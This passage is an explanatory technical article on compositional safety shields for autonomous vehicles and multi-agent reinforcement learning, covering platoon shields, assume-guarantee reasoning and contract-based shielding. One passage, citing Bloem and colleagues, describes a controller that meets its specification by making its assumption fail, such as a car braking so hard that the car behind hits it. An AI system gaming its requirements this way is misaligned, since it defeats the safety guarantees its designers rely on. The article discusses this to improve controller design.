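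Splitting helps even more when the robots can't see everything. In another set of runs, a controlled robot could see an uncontrolled one only when it was in a neighbouring cell, so the tool had to track sets of possible positions. With three controlled robots that had to avoid collisions on a 4 × 4 grid, central synthesis took 144 seconds and the split method took 0.9 seconds. On a 6 × 6 grid, central synthesis timed out and the split method took 17.7 seconds.

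In all of these runs, the controlled robots are assumed to share what they see instantly and without errors, and each robot's strategy depends on the state of the whole team. Alur and colleagues make this assumption because the general problem, with several players who each have partial information, is undecidable. Vehicles from different makers rarely have such a connection. They can do without one if each vehicle has its own shield and there are guarantees about how its neighbours will behave.

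### Lane keeping and cruise control in one car

Separately designed controllers can also share a single vehicle. A lane keeper steers, while adaptive cruise control accelerates and brakes to hold a set speed and a safe distance. UPPAAL's cruise-control example covers only speed and distance. If a lane keeper added 21 offsets from the centre of the lane and 21 headings, the two-car model would grow from 50,944 states to about 22.5 million. A separate lane keeper that tracks only offset, heading and its own car's 16 speeds would have 7,056 states, so the two separate problems would have 58,000 in total.

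The two controllers give different commands, so they can never ask for opposite values of the same one. But both use the grip of the same tyres. Let v be the speed, R the radius of a bend and b the braking deceleration. Steering through the bend takes a sideways acceleration of v²/R, and the tyres hold only if

(v²/R)² + b² ≤ G²

where G is the total grip, about 10 m/s² on a good dry road. In a bend of radius 50 m at 20 m/s, steering uses 8 m/s² and leaves 6 m/s² for braking.

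A cruise controller whose model includes only a straight road assumes the full 10 m/s² of braking, which stops a car from 20 m/s in 20 m. In the bend, the shortest possible stop takes 23.2 m, even if the car brakes harder as soon as its falling speed frees grip from cornering. If the car comes round the bend at 20 m/s, 21 m behind a stationary queue, the cruise controller's shield classifies the state as safe, but the car will either hit the queue or leave its lane.

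The lane keeper has the opposite problem. If it assumes that all the grip is available for steering, it can hold the bend at up to 22.4 m/s. But if the cruise control is set to 25 m/s and the road is clear, the car will enter the bend at a speed that needs 12.5 m/s² of grip, which is more than the tyres can provide.

Each design is safe only under an assumption about the other. The lane keeper must assume that the car never exceeds 20 m/s in this bend and never brakes harder than 6 m/s². It guarantees that steering uses no more than 8 m/s². The cruise controller assumes this steering limit and guarantees the limits on speed and braking. The combined acceleration is then at most √(8² + 6²) = 10 m/s², so the tyres hold.

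Splitting the problem this way requires a longer safe gap. With braking fixed at 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 m to stop, 10 m more than with a joint controller that shifts grip from steering to braking as the car slows. The two guarantees also depend on each other, so the argument can be circular unless it specifies which guarantee must hold first at each moment.

### Cutting the journey into stages

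When a designer cuts a journey into stages, each stage has a set I of states in which its strategy may start and a set E of states in which it may end. The strategy must keep every run from I safe until the run reaches E. The stages join safely if

Eᵢ ⊆ Iᵢ₊₁ for every stage i,

which means that every state in which one stage may end is a safe starting state of the next. The last stage must end somewhere the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a parking space. The condition is the same whether the cut is a place, such as a stop line, or a moment, such as the fifth second of the plan. In the UPPAAL templates with separate sensing and decision periods, the natural place for a cut is a decision point.

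A plan of twenty decisions with three possible actions each has about 3.5 billion action sequences. If a designer splits it into four equal stages, each stage has 243 sequences, but the model checker must examine them from every state in which that stage may start. With 10,000 starting states per stage, the total is about 9.7 million sequences, roughly 360 times fewer than for the whole plan.

One example is a left turn in right-hand traffic, split into stages for approaching the stop line, crossing the oncoming lane and driving on the road beyond. The oncoming lane begins 3 m past the line, and the turning car clears it after 12 m. The car brakes at up to 4 m/s² and drives at no more than 8 m/s in the turn.

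A car that reaches the line at 4 m/s can stop within 2 m, short of the oncoming lane, so it can always wait. At 8 m/s it needs 8 m, which is too far, so it must complete the 1.5-second turn. If an oncoming car could arrive after 1 second, the turning car has no safe action. A designer who checks the approach only for collisions before the line would accept an arrival at 8 m/s, and the crossing strategy may be safe for a car that starts at 4 m/s. The crash is possible because the approach strategy can end in a state that the crossing strategy doesn't cover.

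Restricting how the approach may end can restore the condition. The car must reach the line either at 4 m/s or with more than 1.5 seconds left before any oncoming car can arrive. Slowing from 8 to 4 m/s takes 6 m, so the car must decide at least 6 m before the line whether to slow down.

The road beyond the turn also restricts when the car can cross. If a queue there ends 11 m past the line, the car doesn't have the 12 m it needs to clear the oncoming lane, so it would either hit the queue or stop with its tail in that lane. The car should therefore not start the crossing, and the state at the stop line must include where the queue ends. This makes it easiest to work backwards from the last stage, as in a shield computation.

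The choice of cut affects how much information is needed to describe the safe starting states. A slow car at the stop line is safe whatever the oncoming traffic does, so safety there depends mostly on the car's speed. If the cut ran through the middle of the oncoming lane, the car could not wait there, and the safe starting states would depend on the exact position and speed of every approaching vehicle.

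Splitting a problem badly can also make it look unsolvable when it isn't. When Gu and colleagues search a whole scenario exhaustively in UPPAAL and find no strategy, none exists in the model. A staged search, however, may fail only because one stage had to meet an unnecessarily strict condition before the next could begin, such as every car stopping at the line even on an empty road.

### Learning a plan region by region

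Driving in stages also helps when the difficulty is learning a good plan rather than proving it safe. In *Energy-Efficient Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Using UPPAAL Stratego*, Naeem, Gu and colleagues plan routes for battery-powered vehicles to save energy or time. UPPAAL Stratego is the version of UPPAAL that learns strategies from simulation. They model the problem as a game in which the vehicle's movement follows differential equations and its surroundings behave at random. They solve it with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state.

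Q-learning over the whole map proved insufficient when the environment was large. Concatenated Motion Planning instead divides the map into regions, learns a plan for each region and joins the plans. In an industrial use case, it produced a plan faster than learning over the whole map and could handle more complex models.

Combined plans meet the joining condition only if each region's plan works from every point where the previous one may end, and a learned plan is reliable only in places the training runs reached often enough. Energy use is a separate problem, because using the least energy in each region may not minimize the total. Suppose a vehicle can leave a region by a valley exit using 10 units of energy or by a hill exit using 12. If the next region takes 20 units from the valley and 12 from the hill, choosing the valley exit leads to a total of 30 units instead of 24. To avoid this,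 each region's plan would need an estimate of the energy required after each exit.

### Splitting a shield when the vehicle can't see everything

Sensors may not reveal the exact state, for example when a parked van hides part of the road. A shield must then choose actions that are safe in every state the vehicle might be in, so it works on sets of states. A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, which makes the explosion far worse.

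Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide a partially observable model into regions and compute one shield for each. Their running example is an 8 × 8 grid with traps, in which an agent may slip and move two cells instead of one. The agent can observe only whether its current cell is a trap, the exit or neither. The full model has 65 states, so there are up to 3.7 × 10¹⁹ sets of states the agent might be in. A model of one quarter of the grid has 37 states and up to 1.4 × 10¹¹ such sets.

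Each regional model also includes the cells just outside its border that the agent can reach in one step. If one of these cells is a trap, the regional shield treats the step into it as unsafe. Otherwise the model stops there, and the neighbouring region's model covers what follows. Carr and colleagues meet the joining condition by letting each region's model start from any state through which the agent could enter the region, instead of restricting the ending states. This is simple, but it works only if the agent can stay safe in the next region from all of those starting states.

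As the agent moves, it tracks the set of cells it could be in and divides this set by region. Each regional shield lists the actions that are safe for its own part, and the agent chooses an action that appears on every list. Carr and colleagues prove that an agent that follows this rule never enters a trap, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the lists have an action in common.

Suppose the agent could be in either of two cells that lie in neighbouring regions. The shield for one region allows only a move up, and the shield for the other allows only a move down. Both shields are correct, but together they leave the agent with no allowed action. A single shield for the whole grid would have classed this set of two cells as unsafe and kept the agent from reaching a point where it could be in either.

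The table gives some of their computing times. Calculations that ran longer than 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours) count as timed out. In the *Evade* task an agent must escape a faster robot, and in *Intercept* it must catch one.

| Task | States in the full model | One shield | Regional shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with traps, size 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Grid with traps, size 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
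| Grid with traps, size 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Grid with traps, size 20 | 401 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| Evade, size 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept, size 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

The largest model for which Carr and colleagues computed a single shield has 10,368 states, and the largest of known size for which they computed regional shields has 49,235, less than five times as many. They also solved a larger version of Evade, whose size is unknown because the full model was too big to build. They say that their method handles models two orders of magnitude larger than a single shield can, but the published sizes support a smaller figure.

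In the learning experiments, agents without a shield broke the safety rule 3,153 times on average during training and 1,023 times afterwards, while agents with either kind of shield never did. Regional shields slowed learning. During training, 75% of runs with regional shields reached the goal, compared with 90% under a single shield, though the rate was 95% for both after training.

Carr and colleagues chose the regions by hand, mostly as quarters of the grid. They suggest that software could instead look for parts of the model with few transitions between them, which would leave fewer states to check at each border. On a road map, such a search should tend to place borders at points like the stop line, where traffic passes through a single lane, rather than across the middle of an intersection.

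## One shield per vehicle: promises in a fixed order

A single shield for a ten-car platoon would be far too large to compute, and each car would need to know the state of the whole platoon at every moment to follow it. In their 2024 paper on the platoon, Brorholt and colleagues instead compute a local shield for each car over only what that car observes. They call the collection a distributed shield. Earlier methods for several agents often relied on communication, such as nearby agents sending one another their planned trajectories. Cars with a distributed shield exchange no messages on the road, because the designer decides beforehand which car is responsible for which gap.

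The cars are numbered from back to front, so car 1 drives last and car 10 leads. No agent controls car 10. Car i observes its own speed vᵢ, the speed vᵢ₊₁ of the car ahead and the gap dᵢ between them.

### What one agent observes

A projection keeps some variables of a state and drops the others. In a platoon of three, a full state is (v₁, v₂, v₃, d₁, d₂), and its projection for car 1 is (v₁, v₂, d₁). Many full states share this projection, because v₃ and d₂ can have any value.

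The states of the agent's projected model are its observations. The model has a transition from one observation to another under an action if some full state that produces the first observation can lead to some full state that produces the second while the agent takes that action. The hidden variables and the other agents' choices therefore become part of the environment, and the local shield has to handle every possible combination of them. Every run of the full model has a counterpart in the projected model.

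The designer must also project the safety property. The obvious method, which counts an observation as safe if at least one safe full state projects to it, is unsound. Brorholt and colleagues show the error with two agents that control one bit each. Both bits start at 0, and in one step each agent leaves its bit at 0 or sets it to 1. Every outcome is safe except (1, 1).

Each agent observes only its own bit. For the first agent, a 0 fits the safe state (0, 0) and a 1 fits the safe state (1, 0), so both observations count as safe and its local shield allows both actions. The second agent's shield also allows both actions, for the same reason. If both agents then set their bits, the system ends up in (1, 1).

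The restricted projection counts an observation o as safe only if every full state behind it is safe:

restricted(φ) = { o : every state s that projects to o lies in φ }

A 1 could now mean (1, 1), so it counts as unsafe, and both agents must leave their bits at 0.

A local shield that keeps its agent inside the restricted projection of a property φᵢ also keeps the full system inside φᵢ. Every run of the full system under this shield has a counterpart in the projected model, and the shield keeps that counterpart inside the restricted projection. Since the restricted projection excludes the projection of every full state outside φᵢ, the full system can't reach such a state.

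In the platoon, both kinds of projection give the same result. Car i must keep 0 < dᵢ < 200 and observes dᵢ directly, so hidden variables don't affect whether a state meets this requirement.

### Safe actions that local shields forbid

In the two-bit example, a single shield over both bits would allow (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the local shields allow only (0, 0). *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has an example with the same structure, in which the team earns the most reward from (1, 0), so the local shields rule out the best safe choice. With local shields like these, two cars that meet at a one-lane bridge would both wait indefinitely.

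*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* keeps more of these choices by splitting a central shield into local ones. In each state, the algorithm starts from one known safe joint action. It then adds actions to each agent's list as long as every combination of listed actions stays safe. If it starts from (1, 0), the first agent may choose either value and the second must stay at 0. In several tasks, agents with the split shields performed about as well as agents with the central one. However, the algorithm needs the central shield as input, so it can't help with a platoon whose central shield can't be computed.

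### Why a middle car has no shield of its own

When two cars in the platoon model touch, both are damaged and stop, and their controllers can no longer affect them. Car 2 therefore has no local shield if its only requirement is to keep a safe gap to car 3.

Car 2 doesn't observe the gap behind it, so its projected model has to allow for car 1 hitting it at any moment. Once car 2 is damaged, it can't respond to car 3, which may reverse into it or drive away. If car 3 drives away at 20 m/s from a gap of 20 m, the gap reaches the 200 m limit after nine seconds.

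The backward computation therefore adds the damaged states to the bad set. It then adds every other state, because car 2 may be hit from behind whatever it does, and no safe state remains. Adding d₁ to car 2's observations doesn't help either. Car 2 could then see a collision coming, but could avoid it only by speeding up, and car 3 may be in the way.

Human drivers deal with this by expecting the driver behind to keep a safe distance. Brorholt and colleagues build this expectation into the computation. Car 1's shield guarantees that d₁ stays above 0, so the designer can delete from car 2's model every transition in which car 1 hits it. This leaves the ordinary two-car model, which has a shield. Car 2's shield then provides the same guarantee for car 3, and so on up the platoon.

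### The assume-guarantee theorem

The general rule adapts one for verifying concurrent programs, in which each component's proof may assume what the previous component guarantees. For n agents in a full model M, the designer chooses a local guarantee φᵢ for each agent, a safety property that the agent promises to keep. Together, the guarantees must imply the overall safety property. The agents' numbers fix the order, so agent i may rely only on φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁. The following steps apply to each agent i:

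1. Take the most permissive shield for φ₁ ∩ … ∩ φᵢ₋₁ and delete from M every transition that it forbids.
2. Project what remains of M to agent i's observations.
3. Find a local shield that keeps this projected model inside the restricted projection of φᵢ.

If step 3 succeeds for every agent and the local shields are compatible, then all the shields together keep M inside every φᵢ.

The proof goes through the agents in order. Agent 1 has no earlier guarantees to rely on, so step 1 deletes nothing. By the argument about restricted projections, agent 1's shield keeps M inside φ₁.

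The same argument shows that agent 2's shield maintains φ₂ in the model left after step 1, which is M under the most permissive shield for φ₁. On the road, agent 1 uses its own local shield, which may forbid more actions. The most permissive shield allows every action that any shield for φ₁, including agent 1's, allows, so the real system has no transitions that were missing from that model. Removing transitions can't create new runs, so agent 2's shield also maintains φ₂ in the real system.

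The first two shields together form a shield for φ₁ ∩ φ₂, so the same reasoning applies to agent 3 and then to each agent after it. The proof also implies that a manufacturer could replace car 1's shield with any other local shield that maintains φ₁, without anyone recomputing the other cars' shields.

Taken literally, step 1 requires computing a shield over the full state space, which is what the method is supposed to avoid. In the platoon, the designer can skip this computation and write down the projected model directly, because the guarantees of the cars behind change car i's model only by ensuring that nothing hits it from behind. In other systems, the effect of a guarantee on a neighbour may be harder to see. The designer then needs a model of the neighbour's surroundings that allows at least every behaviour the real surroundings allow.

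Two shields are compatible if they allow at least one common action in every state. In the previous section, the shields for the car caught between a stationary car and a lorry were incompatible because both controlled the same brake. In the platoon, each local shield restricts only its own car's acceleration, and any choice by one car can be combined with any choice by another, so the shields are always compatible. The condition matters when agents share an actuator or when one agent's choice limits what another can physically do.

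The fixed order rules out circular arguments, in which two guarantees depend only on each other and can fail together. The platoon comes close to such a circle. If car 2 hit car 3 and stopped instantly, car 1 would be following a car that slows far more sharply than 2 m/s². Car 1 comes first in the order, so its designer may not assume that car 2 avoids this crash. A two-car shield that ignores sudden stops is still safe, but showing this requires an argument about time. Every car keeps to the normal accelerations until the first crash, and each shield can handle those accelerations, so a first crash cannot happen.

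### Choosing the promises

The theorem takes the local guarantees as given. Brorholt and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, call finding them "an art" and leave an automatic search to future work. Finding guarantees for the platoon was easy because its overall requirement is already a list with one gap per car. In their other test, a simulated chemical plant with ten storage units, only the last two units had to avoid running empty, but the local shields could ensure this only after the guarantees for all ten units included it.

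If a promise is badly chosen, the shield computation fails during design instead of producing an unsafe shield. When the promise is too weak, no shield exists for the agent that relies on it. For example, if car 1 promised only to stay within 200 m of car 2, it could still hit car 2. A promise can also be too strong for the agent making it to have a shield. Car 1 can't promise to keep the gap at exactly 20 m, because it chooses its acceleration without knowing what car 2 will choose. The designer still has to check separately that the promises together imply the overall requirement.

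A promise can also bring back some of the safe choices that local shields forbid. In the two-bit example, the second agent can promise to always leave its bit at 0. This rules out (1, 1), so the first agent needs no restriction and the team can choose (1, 0) again, though it can no longer choose (0, 1). At the narrow bridge, the equivalent would be a rule that the car from the north always gives way, whereas a central controller could decide each time which car should wait.

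### Drivers who have promised nothing

On a public road, the car behind usually has a human driver and no shield, so it may break the promise that the middle car's shield relies on. Crash reports for Waymo's driverless taxis give an idea of how often this happens, although they don't involve shields of this kind.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024 and counted the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, the other vehicle struck the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo struck the other vehicle twice. Per mile, Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers in the same areas. Waymos were hit from behind 40% less often, but the sample is small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

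*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, covers 78 later crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, from August 2025 to March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo had stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time, so these rear-end crashes happened at most about once every two million miles.

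If the designer treats the driver behind as part of the environment, the middle car has no shield. A weaker requirement is that the middle car never hits the car ahead unless it has first been hit by another vehicle. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes two problems with requirements of this form.

Once the assumption fails, any behaviour satisfies the requirement. Bloem and colleagues give the example of an air traffic system that only has to work if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When too many arrive, the system could stop serving planes altogether and still meet its specification. A controller can also satisfy the requirement by making the assumption fail. They compare this to a coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures one of the players. A car could do the same by braking so sharply that the car behind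 runs into it.

The distributed shield largely avoids these problems. Car 1's shield covers every move that car 2 can make in the model, so car 2 can't provoke a collision as long as car 1 has a shield. Car 2's shield only matches observations to allowed actions, so it can remain in use after a light bump from behind.

A harder bump may put the car in a state where the shield has no safe action. In the small model from earlier, a car driving at 2 m/s, 2 m behind a stationary car, can still brake in time. If a bump speeds it up to 4 m/s, it needs 5 m. Bloem and colleagues argue that a controller should still do as well as it can then, which here would mean braking as hard as possible.

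A vehicle that cuts in creates a new gap without warning, yet it breaks no promise about the car behind. If a car merges at 2 m/s, 3 m ahead of a car driving at 4 m/s, the gap is 1 m shorter than the smallest safe gap. The theorem covers only runs that start in states from which every local shield can guarantee safety, so the designer needs a separate rule for cut-ins that leave too small a gap.

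*Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) proposes that a self-driving car should guarantee that it follows one fixed set of rules but assume a wider range of behaviour from others, including drivers who don't always obey the law. Each agent's guarantees must fall within what the others assume, or nobody can guarantee correct behaviour. If they do, the framework can define which actions put an agent at fault. In the platoon, for instance, the middle car would assume that its follower may react late. But if it must also assume that the follower may hit it whatever it does, it again has no shield.

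### Computing times for the platoon

Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing the central shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. At that rate, it would have taken more than 16 days. They cut the maximum gap from 200 m to 50 m so that the computation could finish. With that limit, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute, compared with 3 seconds for the distributed shield.

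This is a speed-up of about 1,560 times, which is consistent with the sizes of the two problems. With gaps below 50 m, the three-car model has 784 times as many states as the two-car model, and the algorithm must check nine joint actions in each state instead of three.

Computing one local shield for the full 200 m range took 6.5 seconds. Brorholt and colleagues reused it for all nine controlled cars, changing only the variable names, because the cars have the same kind of observations and the same requirement. An eleventh car would add no computing time. If the cars had different brakes, each combination of a car and the car ahead could need its own shield, but each shield would still involve only two cars.

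The experiment compares computing times but doesn't measure how much closer the cars could follow one another under a central shield. A central shield could allow smaller gaps in some states. In the earlier example, a middle car with enough room ahead holds its speed so that the car 3 m behind it can stop. A local shield can't assume that the middle car will do this, so it requires a gap of 4 m in that state.

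### Training the cars in sequence

A learning algorithm chooses among the actions that the platoon's shields allow. For each car, it tries to minimize the sum of the gaps to the car ahead over a 100-second drive. A single policy for the whole platoon has to pick one of 19,683 joint actions every second. Brorholt and colleagues instead train one car at a time, which they call cascading learning.

The order comes from which cars can influence which others. Car i depends on car j if a change in car j's policy can change the probabilities of what car i observes. Car 9 follows the uncontrolled leader and depends on no other agent. Car 8 depends on car 9, car 7 depends on cars 8 and 9, and so on. Without shields, cars would also depend on those behind them, since a car could hit the one ahead and bring it to a standstill. Shields prevent this, so cars depend only on those ahead of them.

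Training therefore starts with car 9 and moves backwards, the opposite order to the promises, which start with car 1. While car 8 learns, car 9 drives with its finished policy and the cars behind choose their actions at random, since they can't affect what car 8 observes. Brorholt and colleagues prove that each car is then as likely to meet a given situation in training as in the finished platoon. If all the cars learned at once, each would be adapting to neighbours whose behaviour was still changing.

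They also prove that the resulting policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other set of policies lowers one car's cost without raising another's. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy for each car and that this policy is unique. In any other set of policies, the first car in the training order whose policy differs still depends on cars that drive as before. Its original policy was the only best response to those cars, so its cost must rise.

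The total cost may still be higher than necessary, because each car considers only its own gap. Car 9 might copy every change in the leader's speed to stay close, which would make it harder for the eight cars behind to follow. Driving more smoothly would raise car 9's own cost but could reduce the total.

Brorholt and colleagues repeated each training method ten times and evaluated each policy on 1,000 drives. Random driving scored 71,871 on average, where lower is better, or a mean gap of about 80 m. A single shielded policy for all cars did only slightly better and didn't improve with more training. Training the cars in sequence, with the same shield and the same total number of episodes, lowered the score to as little as 26,435, or about 29 m per gap. In Aalborg University's earlier two-car example, a single car learned to follow at an average of 24 m, compared with 138 m under the shield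 alone.

They also tested MAPPO, a standard algorithm for training several agents together, without a shield. Each step in an unsafe state added a penalty of 1,600 to the cost. They found this value by starting at 100 and doubling it until safety began to get worse. The best MAPPO policy had a cost of 16,854, equivalent to a mean gap of about 19 m, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing. Many other MAPPO policies still had costs above 100,000 at the end of training, mainly because of the penalties.

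Part of the difference between 29 m and 19 m comes from preparing for the worst case. Suppose both cars are driving at 10 m/s, the front car brakes until it is reversing at 10 m/s, and the rear car does the same one second later. The gap shrinks by 20 m, so the shield lets the rear car hold its speed only if the gap is at least 21 m. With the model's published probabilities, the chance that the front car makes these ten braking choices in a row is about 1 in 187,000. An algorithm that learns only from average cost is unlikely to learn to prepare for such a rare event.

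The MAPPO runs used default settings and no shield, so we can't separate the effect of the shield from that of the learning algorithm. The two shielded methods are easier to compare because they differ mainly in whether the cars learn together or in sequence.

An earlier platoon study, *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), used local shields but trained one policy for all the cars. Platoons had two to ten cars, and the gaps had to stay above 5 m. No run with shields ended in a crash. Without shields, the number of runs that did ranged from none with six cars to 983 with ten. The paper gives the number of runs as both 1,000 and 10,000, but the average times before a crash fit only 1,000.

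In all five platoon sizes, policies trained without a shield and given one afterwards earned a higher reward than policies trained with it, for example 608 against 342 with ten cars. Brorholt and colleagues found the opposite in their 2023 cruise-control experiment. The 2020 paper calls for more experiments to explain the effect. One possible reason is that its shield replaced the learner's unsafe choices during training, which can make it harder for the learner to tell which action earned the reward.

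Training in sequence also requires that no two agents depend on each other. When two cars in neighbouring lanes merge into one lane, each may have to respond to the other, so neither can finish training first. In that case, Brorholt and colleagues' algorithm stops with an error.

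## Promises that depend on one another, and how to find them

Ordered promises work in a platoon because each gap has one car responsible for it. When two cars merge or meet at a crossing, each may have to rely on a promise from the other. These mutual promises need a different proof, because circular reasoning can make a system that crashes appear safe.

### Two correct proofs and a collision

Suppose two cars reach a crossing that has room for only one. Each car's designer assumes the other car will yield, and programs their own car to drive straight on. Each designer can prove their car is safe under this assumption, because a car that enters an empty crossing hits nothing. Both proofs are correct, but the cars collide because neither one yields.

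The mistake is in combining the proofs. The designers have proved that car 1 keeps its promise if car 2 does, and that car 2 keeps its promise if car 1 does. Both statements are also true when both cars break their promises, so they don't show that either car keeps its promise.

Promises can safely depend on one another in a circle if each relies only on the past. Suppose car 1 keeps its promise in the next step as long as car 2 has kept its own up to now, and vice versa. If both promises hold at the start, neither can be the first to fail. The argument about the first crash in a platoon has this form. This reasoning doesn't work at the crossing, because both cars choose in the same step and the safety of each choice depends on the other.

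### Checking all the promises at once

Omar Adalat, Edwin Hamel-De le Court and Francesco Belardinelli solve this in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by checking all the promises together. They call a list of promises, one per agent, a contract.

The paper's crossing example has the same structure as the two-bit example in the previous section. Each car picks 0 (wait) or 1 (enter), and only (1, 1) is unsafe. Under independent shields, which have no promises to rely on, both cars must wait. If car 2 promises always to pick 0, car 1 may enter.

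On a real road, car 2 would then wait forever, so a better promise is to wait until car 1 has crossed. Adalat and colleagues write promises in a logic that has an operator for this, called weak until. "p weak until q" means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never does.

To check a contract, the algorithm turns each promise into a monitor, a small automaton that reads the run and records whether the promise is still intact. A combined state consists of the state of the environment and the state of every monitor. The algorithm starts with the set W₀ of all combined states and repeatedly shrinks it:

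Wₖ₊₁ = { x : no monitor is broken in x, and each agent has a non-empty list of actions such that every combination of listed actions leads only into Wₖ }

When a round removes nothing, the remaining set is W. The contract passes if the starting state lies in W and the promises together imply the overall safety rule. Each agent's list of actions then serves as its shield.

For the crossing, let each car be before, inside or beyond it, and let a car that is inside always drive on in the next step. Car 2 promises to stay out until car 1 is beyond the crossing. Car 1's promise is the safety rule itself, that the two cars are never inside together. The monitor for car 2's promise has three states (waiting, released, broken) and the monitor for car 1's has two (intact, broken), so there are 9 × 3 × 2 = 54 combined states. The first round removes the 36 with a broken monitor, and the second removes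 none. Only five states can occur from the start:

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 2's monitor | Car 1 may | Car 2 may |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | before | waiting | wait or enter | wait |
| inside | before | waiting | drive on | wait or enter |
| beyond | before | released | – | wait or enter |
| beyond | inside | released | – | drive on |
| beyond | beyond | released | – | – |

Car 1 may enter in the first row because the algorithm pairs car 1's choice only with actions on car 2's list, which doesn't include entering. Here car 1 relies on car 2's promise.

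The proof goes step by step through time instead of from agent to agent. The run starts in W, and every combination of listed actions leads from W back into W. The run therefore never leaves W, no monitor ever breaks, and the promises together imply the safety rule. The proof never uses one promise as evidence for another, so their circular dependence does not invalidate it.

In this construction, an agent's list can depend on the whole combined state, but the agent observes only part of it. In the second row, for example, car 2 must be able to see that car 1 is inside the crossing. Adalat and colleagues add a separate condition that each agent must be able to work out its own list from what it has observed. From the outset, the local shields in the ordered method depend only on observations.

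The logic also can't express that something must eventually happen. In the first row, car 1 may wait forever, and car 2 then waits too. A contract in which each car waits for the other can also pass the check, although neither car ever crosses.

### Choosing a contract by its results

Because safety alone doesn't separate good contracts from useless ones, Adalat and colleagues let the learning process choose. Before training, a program lists candidate promises, combines them into contracts and keeps those that pass. During training, the agents use one contract for a block of episodes (ten in the platoon) and measure the team's average return. The program then picks the contract with the highest value of

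average recent return + β √( log(1 + N) / N_c )

where N_c counts the recent blocks under that contract, N counts all recent blocks, and β is 1 in most of the tests. The second term favours contracts that the program has rarely tried. Older results count for less, because the agents are still learning and an early score may be out of date.

The agents change contracts only between episodes, so every episode is safe. If the library contains a contract that permits the team's best safe policy, that policy remains available, but there is no proof that the selection will find it.

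The tests cover six environments and 15 variants of learning algorithm, each run three times for a million steps. The last column of the table counts the contracts in the library that are stricter than the safety rule.

| Environment | Task | Contracts examined | Passed | Stricter than the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | two cars follow an uncontrolled leader | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Connector | two agents lay routes on a 5 × 5 grid | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
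| Flatland | two trains meet on a single track | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | two agents must load food together | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Pressure Plate | two agents hold doors open for a third | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RWARE | two warehouse robots queue to deliver | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

Pressure Plate shows most clearly what a promise adds. The third agent, the runner, must always have a route back through the doors until it reaches the goal. An independent shield must assume that a door-holder could walk away, so it never lets the runner through the doors. If each holder promises to stay on its plate until the runner reaches the goal, the runner may go through. In Pressure Plate, Connector and RWARE, no set of independent shields can enforce the chosen safety rule.

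Independent shields do exist for the platoon, Flatland and foraging. In these three cases, agents with contract shields earned more reward than agents with independent shields, and nearly as much as a shielded learner that chooses every agent's action centrally. The evidence is learning curves, each from three runs.

When cars in the platoon rely on each other's promises, the gap between them can be smaller. The middle car already relies on the rear car not to hit it. If the middle car also promises to hold its speed when it has room ahead, the rear car can safely drive closer. The candidate promises in the test included following conservatively and leading smoothly.

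The search for promises allowed only one level of operators above the basic propositions and excluded weak until, so the promise that lets car 2 cross eventually was not among the candidates. In every environment except RWARE, the search examined one more contract than the configured limit, which suggests that it stopped at the limit with candidates left over.

### What the check costs

A list may contain a single action, so a combined state survives a round whenever at least one joint action is safe there, which is also what a central shield requires. Checking a contract is therefore a central shield computation on a state space that also contains every monitor, so it doesn't avoid the explosion. For the crossing, the check covers 54 combined states instead of 9.

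This explains why the platoon in the test is so small. Its three cars have about 2,888 combinations of speeds and gaps, not counting the monitors, and the original ranges would give 56,000 times as many. Brorholt and colleagues needed 78 minutes to compute one central shield for three cars with gaps below 50 m. If checking one contract took that long, checking the 22 that passed would take more than a day, and checking all 12,001 would take almost two years. The test for whether the promises imply the safety rule comes first and discards some candidates with little computation.

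The number of candidates also grows exponentially. With 100 possible promises per agent there are 10,000 contracts for two agents and 10²⁰ for ten.

Training itself is no slower. In the platoon, one learner took 44 minutes with contract shields and 46 with independent ones. These times exclude building the library, and Adalat and colleagues don't report how long that took.

Contract shields therefore suit small groups that need close coordination, while ordered promises suit long chains. A designer could combine them by treating two merging cars as a single agent in the order, which makes one joint promise to the cars around it. The merging pair and the car ahead would then form a three-car problem, which is feasible only over short ranges.

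Central computation also reached its limit early on the grid maps in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), where synthesizing a central shield failed for more than two agents. Dividing each map into blocks of 3 × 3 cells, with one shield per block, worked and prevented every collision. The equivalent on a road would be a shield for each junction that directs whichever cars are there.

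### Splitting a finished shield

In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Daniel Melcer, Christopher Amato and Stavros Tripakis produce similar local lists without promises, by splitting a finished central shield. At the crossing, their algorithm might start with only "wait" on each car's list and then add "enter" to car 1's list. It then can't add "enter" to car 2's list, because the two lists together would allow both cars to enter at once.

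Car 1 gets the right of way only because the algorithm processed it first. In a contract, the designer or the learning process determines which car yields, and a promise can extend over many steps.

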